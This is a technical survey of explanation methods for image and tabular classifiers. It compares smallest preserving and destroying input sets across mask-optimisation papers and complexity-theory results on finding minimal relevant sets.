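Dabkowski and Gal use Fong and Vedaldi's optimisation procedure to compare the smallest sufficient region with the smallest destroying region in a photograph of seals. They judge both by whether the classifier remains confident in its label. The sufficient region is very small and shows mainly parts of one seal's whiskered face, yet the classifier is over 90% confident in "seal". The destroying region is much larger, and deleting it removes the evidence for seals throughout the picture.

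Redundancy explains the difference, although Dabkowski and Gal don't discuss it in those terms. If each recognisable seal is enough to preserve the prediction, a destroying region has to remove something from every seal. A smooth mask makes the region larger, since it takes out a patch around each place it has to reach. Overlapping evidence within a single animal would also enlarge the region, so one can't tell from the picture how much of the region's size is due to the number of seals.

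The sufficient region may be small because the network needs only a few whiskers, or because the optimiser exploited an artefact. Dabkowski and Gal remark that even a person would find it hard to recognise the preserved image. They show elsewhere that a mask with almost invisible changes can make a classifier lose the label "tabby cat", so an artefact is a real possibility. One photograph can illustrate that the two regions differ, but it can't show which is usually larger.

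### Why deletion masks are sometimes sparser

Wagner, Köhler and colleagues (2019) reported the opposite in *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, where the deletion game generally gave sparser masks than the preservation game. They compared the games visually, on GoogLeNet, and gave no average difference in sparsity.

Their explanation is that small changes to an image are often enough to change the output, for example from one dog breed to another, whereas producing a particular output requires enough evidence for it. This fits their stopping rule, which ended the deletion game when another class overtook the original one and the preservation game when the original class ranked first. They tried 13 values of λ.

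Changing the top label can be much easier than bringing its score near zero. Suppose a network gives "beagle" 0.60 and "basset hound" 0.35, and greying out one ear changes these to 0.45 and 0.50. The top label is now "basset hound", although three quarters of the beagle score remains. Bringing that score near zero might require removing the whole dog. Recognising a breed here resembles an AND, because the label requires evidence of both a dog and the breed, and losing the evidence of the breed is enough to change it. Recognising a seal in an image of several is closer to an OR, because any one of the seals can be enough for the label.

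For a separate benchmark, Wagner and colleagues ran the deletion game until the score fell below 2% of its original value. Comparing mask sizes at the two stopping points would be a good test of the threshold explanation.

The fineness of Wagner and colleagues' masks could also have contributed, though this is an inference and not their explanation. Their masks have a separate value for every colour channel of every pixel, which makes 150,528 values for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, against 784 in Fong and Vedaldi's grid. Such a mask can break up edges or change colours without covering the object. Colour alone mattered a great deal for some classes. After the researchers swapped colour channels, VGG16, another convolutional network, still recognised 83.3% of the minivans it had classified correctly but only 8.3% of the school buses. A per-channel mask might therefore remove the label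 "school bus" by changing the yellow and leaving the bus in place. Preserving the label requires keeping enough of both the shape and the colour.

Adversarial evidence could also make masks smaller, but it could do so in both games. Wagner and colleagues defend against it by blocking gradients that would push a neuron's activation beyond its value on the original image. They tested this on 1,000 images by trying to make four networks predict a class for which the image held no evidence. They succeeded every time on all four networks without the defence, and in at most 0.2% of cases with it.

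The test is convincing where masks invent evidence, but a deleting mask only needs to weaken existing activations, which the defence allows. A few well-placed grey pixels could therefore still exploit a weakness in the network. The defence may also have enlarged the preserving masks. For a picture of an agama lizard, the mask that built up the correct class was much sparser without the defence than with it, presumably because it contained artefacts that made up for missing evidence. When the defence blocks those artefacts, the mask has to keep more of the lizard.

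The replacement value should affect mask size in the same direction. Wagner and colleagues replace removed pixels with grey, while Fong and Vedaldi blur them by default. If a blurred background still supports the original class, fewer pixels need to stay sharp to preserve the prediction, and more need to be blurred to destroy it. Switching to grey would then enlarge the preserving masks and shrink the destroying ones.

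Wagner and colleagues used entropy to measure how evenly several networks spread their probability over 1,000 classes when given each kind of replacement. A perfectly even spread has an entropy of 6.91. VGG16 had an entropy of 6.31 on a grey image but 4.83 on strongly blurred photographs, so blur left more evidence for the network to use. GoogLeNet, the network on which they compared the games, had almost equal values of 4.08 and 4.09. Entropy doesn't show which class the remaining evidence favours, but these values give little reason to think that the replacement explains the result on GoogLeNet.

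The starting mask is probably not a confounder, because Wagner and colleagues also ran both games from an empty mask and got results that looked similar. The loss functions may still be one. Wagner and colleagues used cross-entropy for preservation and the class probability for deletion, so the same λ sets a different trade-off in each game.

Redundancy still mattered in some of their images. To change the label "hockey puck", the deletion game had to remove parts of the players and the stick as well as the puck, and ping-pong balls gave a similar result. The network had learned to use the context as additional evidence. Deletion masks can therefore be sparse in general even though the destroying region in the seal picture is large. Their explanation and the lenient threshold together account for most of the contrast without invoking artefacts, but nobody varied these factors one at a time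 in the experiments described here.

### Requiring both properties

Dabkowski and Gal wanted one region that would serve both purposes. For a mask M, they minimise

λ₁ · roughness(M) + λ₂ · area(M) − log f_c(image with only the region) + λ₃ · f_c(image without the region)^λ₄.

The third term favours masks that preserve the prediction, and the fourth penalises any score that remains after deletion. A second network, trained on 250,000 images, produces such masks in a single pass, at more than 100 images per second. The replacement was switched at random between blur and a random colour with noise, to discourage masks that depend on only one of them.

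Boxes around the resulting masks failed to match the labelled object in 36.9% of ImageNet images with GoogLeNet, compared with 43.1% for Fong and Vedaldi's masks. Fong and Vedaldi had not expected to do well on this test, because a minimal region need not cover the object. The improvement could come from the combined objective, from training a network to produce the masks, or from both. The printed area weight is only 0.001, so shrinking the mask from the whole image to nothing would improve the area term by only 0.001. The masks are therefore better read as regions that preserve the prediction when kept and destroy it when deleted, not as the smallest such regions.

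*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* studies the relation between the two problems more formally. Let v(S) be the model's average output when S is kept and random values replace the rest. With the absolute difference as the measure of distance, the definitions are:

- S is ε-sufficient if |v(N) − v(S)| ≤ ε.
- S is ε-necessary if |v(N \ S) − v(∅)| ≤ ε.

A set is "super" sufficient or necessary if every larger set containing it also qualifies. The combined problem is to choose at most τ components so as to minimise

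α |v(N) − v(S)| + (1 − α) |v(N \ S) − v(∅)|,

where α between 0 and 1 sets the balance. If the minimum is ε, the first difference is at most ε/α and the second at most ε/(1 − α), because neither term can be negative. The weaker guarantee can be very weak. With α = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, the output of the kept set is within 0.056 of the original, but the output after removing the set is only guaranteed to be within 0.5 of the baseline.

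The paper proves that a sufficient set and a necessary set must overlap if at least one of them is super and ε is less than half the distance between v(N) and v(∅). Suppose the two sets were disjoint and the sufficient one were super. The complement of the necessary set would contain the sufficient set, so its output would be within ε of v(N). By the definition of necessity, that output would also be within ε of v(∅). The distance between v(N) and v(∅) would then be at most 2ε, which contradicts the bound on ε. The argument for a super-necessary set is similar.

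The union of a super-sufficient solution of size τ₁ and a super-necessary solution of size τ₂ has both properties. Since the two solutions overlap, their union has fewer than τ₁ + τ₂ components. If one solution contains the other, the larger one has both properties. In the grouped classifier, the solutions have 3 and 5 components and share one, so their union has 7, which is both the minimum found earlier and the largest size consistent with the theorem.

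In general the union need not be the smallest set with both properties. Take eight components, all equal to 1, a baseline of 0 and the model

(x₁ AND x₂) OR (x₁ AND x₃ AND x₄) OR (x₃ AND x₅ AND x₆) OR (x₄ AND x₇ AND x₈).

The smallest preserving set is {1, 2}, and the smallest destroying sets have three components. Combining {1, 2} with any of these destroying sets gives four components. But keeping only {1, 3, 4} preserves the output, and removing it destroys the output. Solving the two problems separately and merging the answers can therefore give a larger set than solving the combined problem.

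### Haemorrhages and smiles

The medical experiment in *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* comes closest to repeating the seal example on more than one image. The researchers optimised masks for 20 brain CT scans that a network had classified as positive for bleeding. The sufficient masks highlighted one or two haemorrhages, but never all of them. The necessary masks covered at least part of every haemorrhage and sometimes covered them completely. They were nearly identical to the masks from the combined objective, as the theorem implies when the sufficient set lies inside the necessary one. The size and smoothness penalties were the same throughout, so they are unlikely to explain the differences between the masks.

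In one scan with several haemorrhages, masking all of them brought the output to about 0.64, the network's output for the average training image. If the cut-off for a positive prediction is 0.5, the network still predicts a haemorrhage, so no set destroys the prediction and the smallest preserving set is empty. Here, calling the masked regions "necessary" means that masking them removes all the evidence this scan adds to the average image, which is a reasonable criterion but different from changing the diagnosis.

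A second experiment used a classifier that detects smiles in celebrity photographs. The sufficient masks covered the smile, and the necessary ones also covered dimples and eyes. When the researchers removed only the smile and let an image generator fill the gap, the generator put a smile back, because the rest of the face implied one. When they also removed the dimples and eyes, about half of the generated faces had no smile.

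This is redundancy in the data, which appears when replacements depend on the kept pixels. It fits the visual result well, but the mask sizes are not directly comparable. The size penalty was ten times as heavy for the sufficiency network as for the necessity network, and the researchers trained both using the average image as the replacement rather than generated faces.

On tabular data, the balance α also affected which features were chosen. The researchers explained 100 predictions from a linear regression and 100 from a random forest, each with ten features. When they allowed only three features, the chosen set moved steadily away from the purely necessary one as they gave more weight to sufficiency. With nine features allowed, the regression's set changed little until α passed 0.8. A combined objective therefore still requires someone to choose between necessity and sufficiency when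 setting α and the size limit.

### Degrees of sufficiency and necessity

*Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* measures necessity and sufficiency as separate probabilities and lists several sets, whereas a combined objective would return one. Both probabilities depend on a distribution of inputs and a condition, such as "these three words are present". The probability of sufficiency is the share of inputs that receive the prediction among those that satisfy the condition, which corresponds to precision. The probability of necessity is the share of inputs that satisfy the condition among those that receive the prediction, which corresponds to recall.

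High sufficiency with low necessity means that other sets of components lead to the same prediction. Suppose we set each component of the grouped classifier to 1 or 0 by a fair coin flip. A complete group has a sufficiency of 1, but it is present in only about 26% of the inputs with output 1. Every input with output 1 contains at least one of the five complete groups. In the threshold classifier that needs any 3 of 15 components, each set of three also has a sufficiency of 1 but is present in only about 13% of the inputs with output 1. But we can't tell from low necessity how many components we must remove to prevent the prediction.

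The paper's algorithm, LENS, checks all the candidate sets, keeps the minimal ones above a sufficiency threshold, and reports the necessity of the whole list. On credit and spam datasets, its best set of each size from one to nine had a higher probability of sufficiency than the same number of top features from SHAP. This is partly because LENS searches for sets with this property, while SHAP ranks features by average contribution. The result still illustrates that the top features in a ranking may not form the most sufficient set of that size.

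For the destructive question, LENS looks for changes that are sufficient for the opposite prediction. In one example from the experiments, a model wrongly classified the film review "read book forget movie" as positive. Keeping "read", "forget" and "movie" was sufficient for the positive prediction, and replacing any one of them reversed it, so the prediction behaved like a logical AND of the three words.

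The duality can fail for a neural network, as it did on another review, correctly classified as negative. Keeping only "choose" or only "even" was enough for the negative prediction, so if v were monotone, any destroying set would have to include both words. Yet replacing "paul" alone reversed the prediction. LENS finds such cases because it tests every subset, which is also why it can't be used directly on images. The paper recommends first grouping low-level inputs into a few meaningful components.

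### Current networks and different sufficient regions

The 2017 and 2019 results are for convolutional networks of that period. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, July 2026) applies a new preservation method, SEAMS, to vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, and to ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network.

SEAMS optimises a full-resolution mask together with a budget α (unrelated to the balance above), and penalises the budget. It rescales the mask values to an average of α and caps them at 1, so the mask keeps at most that share of the image on average. Because keeping more of one pixel leaves less of the budget for the others, most values end up near 0 or 1.

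The method fills removed areas with a mixture of two copies of the image, one heavily blurred and one with strong distortions and colour changes. The distorted copy makes it harder to rely on colours and textures that survive blurring. At each step, the method also randomly crops, rotates or recolours the composite image and requires the network's output to stay close to its output for the original.

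In one test, Trędowicz and colleagues kept the 10% of pixels that each method ranked highest and filled in the rest from their surroundings. With their method, the average probability of the original class was 74.2% for one transformer and 76.3% for another, while the best of the nine competing methods reached 56.4% and 58.9%. Shorter searches did slightly better, with 79.6% after 50 steps compared with 73.1% after 500. They explain that a longer search gives a sparser mask, which ranks fewer pixels. A good small set therefore may not give a good ranking when a larger, fixed share of pixels is kept.

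Trędowicz and colleagues also compared the masks for a small vision transformer and a small ConvNeXt on the same images. When the output to preserve was the class probability, the average overlap between the two networks' masks (shared area divided by combined area) was 0.13, compared with about 0.6 between repeated runs on the same network. The correlations were 0.27 between networks and 0.84 within each. They conclude that the difference reflects the evidence each network selects, not noise in the optimisation.

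SEAMS clearly selects different regions for the two networks, but this doesn't prove that the networks need different regions. If a photograph contains several sufficient regions, SEAMS returns only one for each network, and both regions might work for both networks. Agreement between repeated runs is weaker evidence against this than it seems, because every run starts from the same uniform mask and differs only in the random distortions. A stronger test would be to show each network the region that SEAMS selected for the other. If both predictions stayed the same, the low overlap would be due to redundancy in the photographs. If they changed, the networks would depend on different evidence.

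## Smallest relevant sets in Boolean circuits

An image mask can show that a small region preserves a prediction, but not that every smaller region fails. *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2019) studies how hard it is to find the smallest relevant set, replacing the image classifier with a Boolean circuit. The circuit computes an output of 0 or 1 from n binary inputs, using AND, OR and NOT gates. Every Boolean circuit can be written as a neural network, so a problem that is hard for circuits is at least as hard for networks.

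A set S is δ-relevant if the output stays the same with probability at least δ when we keep the components in S and replace every other component with a fair coin flip. In the terms used so far, S is a preserving set under the random-value rule with independent draws.

### Keeping more can lower v

The paper illustrates circuits with (x₁ AND x₂) OR (NOT x₃). On binary inputs, the network 1 − r(x₃ − r(x₁ + x₂ − 1)) computes the same function, where r(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The input (1, 1, 1) gives the output 1. Since the input has only three components, we can find every value of v by counting.

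| Components kept | Combinations of the rest | Combinations with output 1 | v |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 8 | 5 | 5/8 |
| 3 only | 4 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 1 only, or 2 only | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| 1 and 3, or 2 and 3 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| all three | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Keeping component 3 lowers v from 5/8 to 1/4. The output is always 1 when x₃ is 0, and keeping x₃ at 1 rules that case out. Component 3 is therefore evidence against the output, but components 1 and 2 together outweigh it.

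At δ = 0.7, {1} and {1, 2, 3} are preserving sets, but {1, 3} is not. Because v is not monotone, testing one set may give no information about the others, whereas with a monotone v a failed test would rule out every subset of the tested set. The deletion procedure can also stop too early. A single pass that tries to delete the components in the order 1, 2, 3 returns {1, 2}, although {2} alone is a preserving set.

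As in the earlier example of x₁ OR (NOT x₂), removing more components can restore the prediction. At δ = 0.6, the smallest preserving set is empty because v(∅) = 5/8, but removing component 2 alone destroys the prediction.

Keeping another component can lower v, but it can at most double it. Before we keep component i, v is the average of two probabilities, one with the component at its original value and one with it at the opposite value. For component 3 in the example, 5/8 is the average of 1/4 and 1. Keeping the component leaves only the first probability, which is at most twice the average because the second can't be negative.

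This gives a lower bound on the size of a relevant set. If random inputs receive the original label with probability 1/1000, fixing nine components can raise v to at most 0.512, so a set that reaches δ = 0.9 needs at least ten components, and the minimum may be far larger.

### Choosing a set and checking it

Complexity theory usually deals with yes-or-no questions. Here the question is whether a given circuit and input have a δ-relevant set of at most k components. With n = 100 and k = 10, there are about 17 trillion sets of ten components. Checking one of them by counting means going through all 2⁹⁰ (about 10²⁷) combinations of values for the other 90 components.

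Wäldchen and colleagues proved that for δ from 1/2 up to, but not including, 1, the question is complete for a class called NP^PP. The name combines two simpler classes:

- NP contains the problems where a "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, meaning in a time that grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. The standard example is SAT, which asks whether any assignment of 0s and 1s makes a logical formula true. The assignment itself is the proof.
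- PP contains problems such as whether more than half of all assignments make a formula true. Showing one such assignment proves almost nothing about the total.

A problem is in NP^PP if we could solve it by guessing a candidate and then asking PP questions about it, each answered in a single step. For relevant sets, we would guess S and ask whether v(S) ≥ δ. A problem is complete for NP^PP if it is in the class and every other problem in the class can be translated into it in polynomial time. Some problems of planning under uncertainty are also complete for NP^PP.

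The theorem excludes δ = 1 because checking S is easier in that case. A single combination that changes the output proves that S fails, so there is no need to count combinations.

### How the reduction duplicates variables

The proof starts from E-MAJ-SAT, which was already known to be complete for NP^PP. Given a formula whose variables are split into two blocks, E-MAJ-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment to the first block makes the formula true for more than half of the assignments to the second. Here we choose the values of the first block, whereas in looking for a relevant set we choose only which of the input's values to keep.

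Wäldchen and colleagues duplicate variables to express a choice of values as a choice of which variables to keep. Each variable uᵢ in the first block gets a twin vᵢ, and the input has uᵢ = 0 and vᵢ = 1. Keeping uᵢ then stands for choosing the value 0, and keeping vᵢ for choosing 1.

For this to work, only the cases where every pair of twins agrees should count. The construction adds one more variable, t, and reverses the output whenever t = 1 and some pair of twins differs. Since t is a coin flip, the output is 1 with probability exactly 1/2 in all the cases where twins differ. Overall, the probability that the output is 1 is

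1/2 + (p − 1/2) · a,

where p is the share of second-block assignments that make the formula true for the chosen values, and a is the probability that all the twins agree. If we keep one twin from each of k pairs, the other matches it half the time, so a = 2⁻ᵏ. The result is above 1/2 exactly when p is above 1/2. With three pairs and p = 3/4, for example, it is 17/32.

Keeping both twins of a pair doesn't help, because they always differ and the probability becomes exactly 1/2. Keeping neither averages over the two possible values, so keeping the better twin does at least as well. (The 2019 proof claims that keeping vᵢ in this case leaves the probability unchanged, which isn't true in general, but the averaging argument repairs the step.)

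The first of the two remaining steps changes the threshold from "more than 1/2" to "at least δ" by adding gates whose output is 1 with a suitable probability. The second prevents S from using variables outside the twins, such as t. It replaces each of those variables with three copies and uses only whether an odd number of the copies are 1. If we fix only one or two of the copies, the number of 1s is still equally likely to be odd or even.

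The second step also adds one condition for each twin variable and sets the size limit of S to the number of conditions. Including one component in S can guarantee one condition, and a condition that isn't guaranteed holds with probability 3/4. If three conditions aren't guaranteed, the probability that all conditions hold is at most 27/64, which is below δ. S therefore has at most two components for other uses, which is too few to fix the result of any group of three copies.

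### Approximate answers are hard too

With 50 pairs of twins, the probabilities in this construction differ from 1/2 by at most 2⁻⁵¹. This difference is too small to matter when explaining a prediction. Wäldchen and colleagues therefore also study an easier problem with a probability gap γ. A method must distinguish only between sets with v(S) ≥ δ and sets with v(S) < δ − γ, and any answer is acceptable for sets in between.

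The gap makes checking easy. We can draw random values for the removed components, run the circuit each time and count how often the output stays the same. For any n, when γ = 0.1, 220 draws are enough to give the right answer at least two thirds of the time, and about 2,800 reduce the chance of error to one in a million.

Choosing a small relevant set remains hard. Keeping the whole input is always allowed, and its size is at most n times the smallest possible (the paper writes d for n). The second main theorem is that, even with the probability gap, for any fixed α between 0 and 1, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a size within a factor n^(1−α) of the smallest unless P = NP. That would mean every problem in NP can be solved in polynomial time, which few computer scientists expect.

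The proof encodes a SAT problem in a circuit. Suppose we want to know whether a formula with 100 variables can be true, and we set δ = 0.9 and γ = 0.4. The circuit has ten copies of each variable and treats the variable as 1 only if all ten copies are 1. It also has 9,000,002 extra inputs. It outputs 1 if the formula is true or if all the extra inputs are 1. The input we want to explain has every component equal to 1.

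- If some assignment makes the formula true, we keep all ten copies of each variable that is 1 in that assignment. Each of the other variables is then 0 except with probability 1/1024. The chance that any of them goes wrong is below 0.1, so at most 1,000 components preserve the output with probability 0.9.
- If no assignment makes the formula true, the output can be 1 only through the extra inputs. Keeping 9,000,000 components leaves at least two of those to chance, so the probability is at most 1/4, well below δ − γ = 0.5. Any acceptable set has more than 9,000,000 components.

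A method that always came within a factor of √n (here about 3,000) of the smallest size would return at most about 3 million components in the first case and more than 9 million in the second. We could therefore use the size of the returned set to determine whether the formula can be true, so a fast method would let us solve SAT quickly. With more extra inputs, the same argument works for any other factor n^(1−α).

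The circuit resembles the earlier example of x₁ OR a long AND, where one preserving set had a single component and another, which was irreducible, had 99. This circuit also has two separate ways to produce its output. The long one is easy to see, but finding the short one requires solving the formula.

### What a worst-case result leaves open

These theorems show that a fast method must fail on some circuits, but not that it must fail on a trained image classifier. Nobody in this literature has shown that such classifiers contain anything like a hidden SAT problem. Wäldchen and colleagues stress that their analysis is worst-case and that researchers regularly solve problems that are NP-hard in general. The coin flips are also only one possible distribution of replacements. Random pixels look like noise, and a different distribution would define a different problem.

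The theorems rule out a fast method that gives a useful guarantee on set size for all networks. A researcher can restrict the class of models or use a heuristic with no guarantee. A companion paper by the same group uses such a heuristic, based on a continuous version of the problem.

A few thousand random draws can confirm that a set of 400 pixels found by a heuristic preserves the prediction, but no comparably quick test can confirm that 40 pixels wouldn't have been enough. So when a heuristic returns a large set, we usually can't tell whether the prediction requires that many pixels or the search missed a smaller set.

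### Smallest destroying sets are often easier to find

Under the any-value rule, finding a smallest destroying set is usually easier than finding a smallest preserving set. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan and colleagues summarise 2020 results by Barceló, Monet and colleagues. For a decision tree, finding a smallest preserving set is NP-hard, while finding a smallest destroying set takes polynomial time. For neural networks, the preserving problem is Σ₂ᴾ-hard and the destroying problem is NP-hard.

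The difference comes from how many inputs we have to check. To show that a set destroys the prediction, we need just one input that differs from the original only on that set and gets another label. The size of the smallest destroying set is therefore the smallest number of components we have to change to change the prediction. To show that a set preserves the prediction, we have to rule out every input that agrees with the original on that set and gets another label. The preserving problem therefore has the form "there is a set such that, for all values of the other components, the prediction holds", which is typical of problems in Σ₂ᴾ. In the destroying problem, "for all" becomes "for some", so a single guess can supply both the set and the new values.

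A decision tree shows the difference. It tests one component at a time and ends in a leaf that gives the label. For each leaf with a different label, we can list the components of the original input that must change to reach it. The shortest list is a smallest destroying set, and one pass through the tree finds it.

A preserving set must block all of these leaves by keeping at least one component from every list. This is the hitting-set problem from the duality theorem, and finding a smallest hitting set is NP-hard in general.

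However, the tree may be very large. The grouped classifier from earlier, which outputs 1 if any of five groups of three components is complete, has 243 irreducible destroying sets. Each needs its own leaf, so any decision tree for this classifier has at least 243 leaves with output 0.

The destructive question loses this advantage under the random-value rule, where one changed output is no longer enough to answer it. In the same paper, Bassan and colleagues report that finding even an irreducible set of either kind under this rule is NP-hard for a decision tree. They credit the result for preserving sets to Arenas and colleagues (2022). Under the any-value rule, finding an irreducible preserving set for a tree takes only polynomial time. The results are more favorable for averages over many inputs, which a later section covers.

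### Additive models

Forbidding interactions between components can make the smallest sets computable. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) studies models that calculate a separate number from each component, add these numbers and output 1 if the total is at least 0. The function for each component may be a spline (a smooth curve made of polynomial pieces), a small neural network or a set of boosted trees.

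In these models, we can measure how much each component matters on its own because the components don't interact. Suppose the output is 1. For each component, we calculate how far the total would fall if that component took its worst possible value. Removing a set of components can lower the total by at most the sum of these numbers. The prediction stays the same if that sum is no larger than the original total.

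Suppose a model has five components, with possible losses of 6, 5, 3, 2 and 1, and an original total of 13. To preserve the prediction with as few components as possible, we remove those with the smallest losses first. Removing four lowers the total by 1 + 2 + 3 + 5 = 11, so keeping only the component with a loss of 6 is enough. To destroy the prediction, we remove those with the largest losses first. The first two lower the total by 11 and the third brings the loss to 14, so the smallest destroying set has three components.

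Both sets come from the top of the same ranking, which was impossible in the grouped classifier. This example also has redundancy, since keeping only component 2 preserves the prediction too. Redundancy alone therefore doesn't prevent a single ranking from producing both sets. The grouped classifier had no such ranking because the value of a component depended on which others we had kept.

The threshold classifier that needs at least three of nine components is additive too. Each component has a possible loss of 1, and the original total is 9 − 3 = 6, so we can remove six components without changing the output, but not seven. This agrees with the earlier results of 3 and 7.

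The remaining difficulty is to find the worst value of each component. If a component can take only a few values, a program can try them all. For a spline, it can calculate the minimum directly. For a small neural network with a continuous input, finding the minimum can itself be hard, even with only one input. Bassan and colleagues give the complexity for all of these cases and compare it with that of ordinary networks, all under the any-value rule:

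| Model | Smallest preserving set | Smallest destroying set |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network or tree ensemble | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | NP-complete |
| Additive, few possible values per component | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Additive, made of splines | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Additive, made of networks or boosted trees, many or continuous values | coNP-hard, in Δ₂ᴾ | NP-complete |

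The class coNP is the counterpart of NP for problems where a "no" answer has a short proof. Δ₂ᴾ contains the problems solvable with a polynomial number of calls to an NP solver, and most theorists believe it is smaller than Σ₂ᴾ. In the last row, additivity therefore makes the preserving problem easier but leaves the destroying problem in the same class as for an ordinary network.

Bassan and colleagues suggest dividing continuous inputs into a few intervals, as many additive models already do, so that the fast algorithms apply. The guarantee then covers only the listed values, which is enough if the model itself uses the intervals.

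### Allowing a few interactions

Additive models often predict less accurately because they ignore interactions. Refaeli and colleagues study models between the two extremes, where each small network may read several components. They prove that finding a smallest preserving set becomes Σ₂ᴾ-hard again, even with a fixed limit on how many components each network reads.

The proof uses formulas that are true if at least one of several short conditions holds. A separate small network tests each condition and returns 1 if it holds. The model adds up the results and subtracts 1/2, so the total is positive exactly when the formula is true. Finding a smallest preserving set for this model therefore includes a problem about formulas that earlier researchers had shown to be Σ₂ᴾ-hard.

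The grouped classifier is a model of this kind, with one condition for each group. Its smallest sets are easy to find, however, because the groups don't overlap. Its original total is 5 − 1/2 = 4.5, and each incomplete group lowers it by 1, so the output changes only when all five groups are incomplete.

Refaeli and colleagues turn this idea into an algorithm for sparse models. They merge networks with shared components into blocks, so that no component belongs to more than one block. For every subset of every block, a verifier (a program that proves limits on a network's output) finds a lower and an upper bound on the possible loss. An optimiser then searches for the smallest preserving set twice, once with the lower bounds and once with the upper bounds. If the two sizes match, the answer is exact. If not, the verifier narrows the bounds. The number of rounds grows linearly with the size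 of the model if the blocks stay small. With small changes, the same algorithm finds smallest destroying sets.

For models with large overlapping blocks, they use the cautious test described earlier, in which each small network may receive its own worst-case values. In their example, two networks both read x₂. With x₂ = 0, the networks return −2 and 3, and with x₂ = 1 they return 3 and −2, so the total is 1 either way. The cautious test adds the lowest value from each network, −2, and gets −4.

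It would therefore report that changing x₂ destroys the prediction, although no value of x₂ destroys it. This is why the method for overlapping models doesn't work for destroying sets.

### How far exact search gets

Refaeli and colleagues tested their methods on nine tabular datasets with 8 to 30 components, mostly allowing each continuous component to change by at most 0.1 after standardisation. They compared these methods with two versions of the deletion procedure, one of which tried the least sensitive components first. In the sparse models, the exact method found the smallest sets on average for all nine datasets. On HELOC, a dataset of credit applications, it kept 21.1% of the components, compared with 55.2% and 62.3% for the two deletion procedures.

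Differences this large probably overstate the advantage of an exact minimum. On HELOC the deletion runs took about 50 minutes on average, close to the one-hour limit mentioned in the paper's other experiments, so many may have stopped before trying every component. On the four datasets where the sensitivity-guided version averaged less than three minutes, its sets were only 0.1 to 4 percentage points larger. With overlapping blocks, the cautious method had the smallest average on only four of the nine datasets.

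Exhaustive search was practical only for very small inputs. It solved every case tried on the two datasets with 8 components, 14 of 61 cases with 13 components, and none of 200 cases with 20 components. On those two 8-component datasets, the cautious method kept averages of 0.82 and 1.57 components, compared with 0.62 and 1.26 for exhaustive search.

A search based on hitting sets, which should also be exact, averaged 1.17 on the second dataset. Both searches reportedly solved all 4,128 cases, so they can't both have found the true minimum under the same test. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

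An average below 1 means that the smallest preserving set was often empty, because the prediction couldn't change even when every component moved by up to 0.1. The size of these sets depends heavily on the removal rule. On a heart disease dataset, the cautious method kept 29.1% of the components when changes were limited to 0.1 and 61.2% when continuous components could take any value in the range of the training data.

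The problem soon becomes hard again as interactions grow. On a bike-rental dataset, the exact method solved essentially every case when each network took up to two or three components as input. When networks could take four and the largest block had six, it solved only 1,096 of 3,450 cases within an hour each, while the model's accuracy rose only from 91.6% to 93.0%.

Refaeli and colleagues also tried to extend the method to ordinary networks. They trained a network, detected its most important interactions and built a sparse additive model from them. On two medical datasets, the blocks had at most four components, and the exact method solved every case. The additive models were 2.6 and 3.3 percentage points less accurate than the original networks. The guarantees apply only to the additive models, so a smallest preserving set found this way may not preserve the original network's prediction.

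## Ranking pixels by rate and distortion

Alongside the hardness results for Boolean circuits, *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) proposed a heuristic for finding small preserving sets in images, called rate-distortion explanations (RDE). Like the preservation game, RDE returns a mask for one prediction. A 2021 extension ranks all the pixels, so we can compare a ranking with masks optimised separately for each size.

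### Rate and distortion

The name comes from the theory of lossy data compression, which studies how much of a signal one can discard before the reconstruction becomes too poor. Macdonald and colleagues explain the analogy with Alice and Bob, who have the same classifier. Alice has a picture that the classifier labels "monkey", but can send Bob only a limited number of its pixels. Bob fills in the rest with random values and runs the classifier. The number of pixels Alice sends is the rate, and the average squared error in Bob's score is the distortion.

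Write f for the classifier's score and y for an input that agrees with x on the set S and has random values elsewhere. The 2019 definition of the distortion is

D(S) = the average of ½ (f(x) − f(y))².

The rate-distortion function R(ε) is the size of the smallest set with D(S) ≤ ε. If f outputs only 0 or 1, the squared error is 1 when the output changes and 0 otherwise, so D(S) = (1 − v(S))/2. Finding R(ε) is then the same problem as finding the smallest preserving set under the random-value rule.

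With real-valued scores, the distortion also penalises increases in the score. In Fong and Vedaldi's picture of a truck, for example, blurring the back bumper raised the truck score. A method that is only required to keep the truck score high can discard the bumper, but RDE counts the rise as an error, which is some reason to keep the bumper. The experiments use the score before the network converts it to a probability. That score has no upper limit, so it can rise even when the predicted probability is already high.

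As in the image masks described earlier, RDE relaxes the choice of a set by giving each component a value sᵢ between 0 and 1. The input becomes sᵢxᵢ + (1 − sᵢ)nᵢ, where nᵢ is random noise, and the objective is to minimise

D(s) + λ Σ sᵢ.

The rate is now the sum of the mask values. Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) note in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions* that this follows the preserving one of Fong and Vedaldi's two games. But RDE has no smoothness penalty, so its masks can consist of scattered pixels.

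The sum of the mask values is not the same as the number of pixels kept. Suppose a score is the sum of two components, both equal to the average of the noise, and the noise has variance 1. If we keep one component, the score has variance 1. If we set both mask values to 1/2, the noise in each component is halved and the score has variance 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. The mask (1/2, 1/2) doesn't correspond to any set, but it has the same sum as a one-component set and half the distortion.

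The average in D(s) is also hard to compute for a deep network. In 2019, Macdonald and colleagues approximated it with assumed density filtering, which is faster than random sampling. This method treats the values entering each layer as normally distributed, computes the mean and variance of the layer's output, and passes them to the next layer. This gives a formula for the distortion that gradient descent can minimise, but nobody has bounded the approximation error. They used random samples in their evaluation, so a mask could not score well merely because of errors in the approximation.

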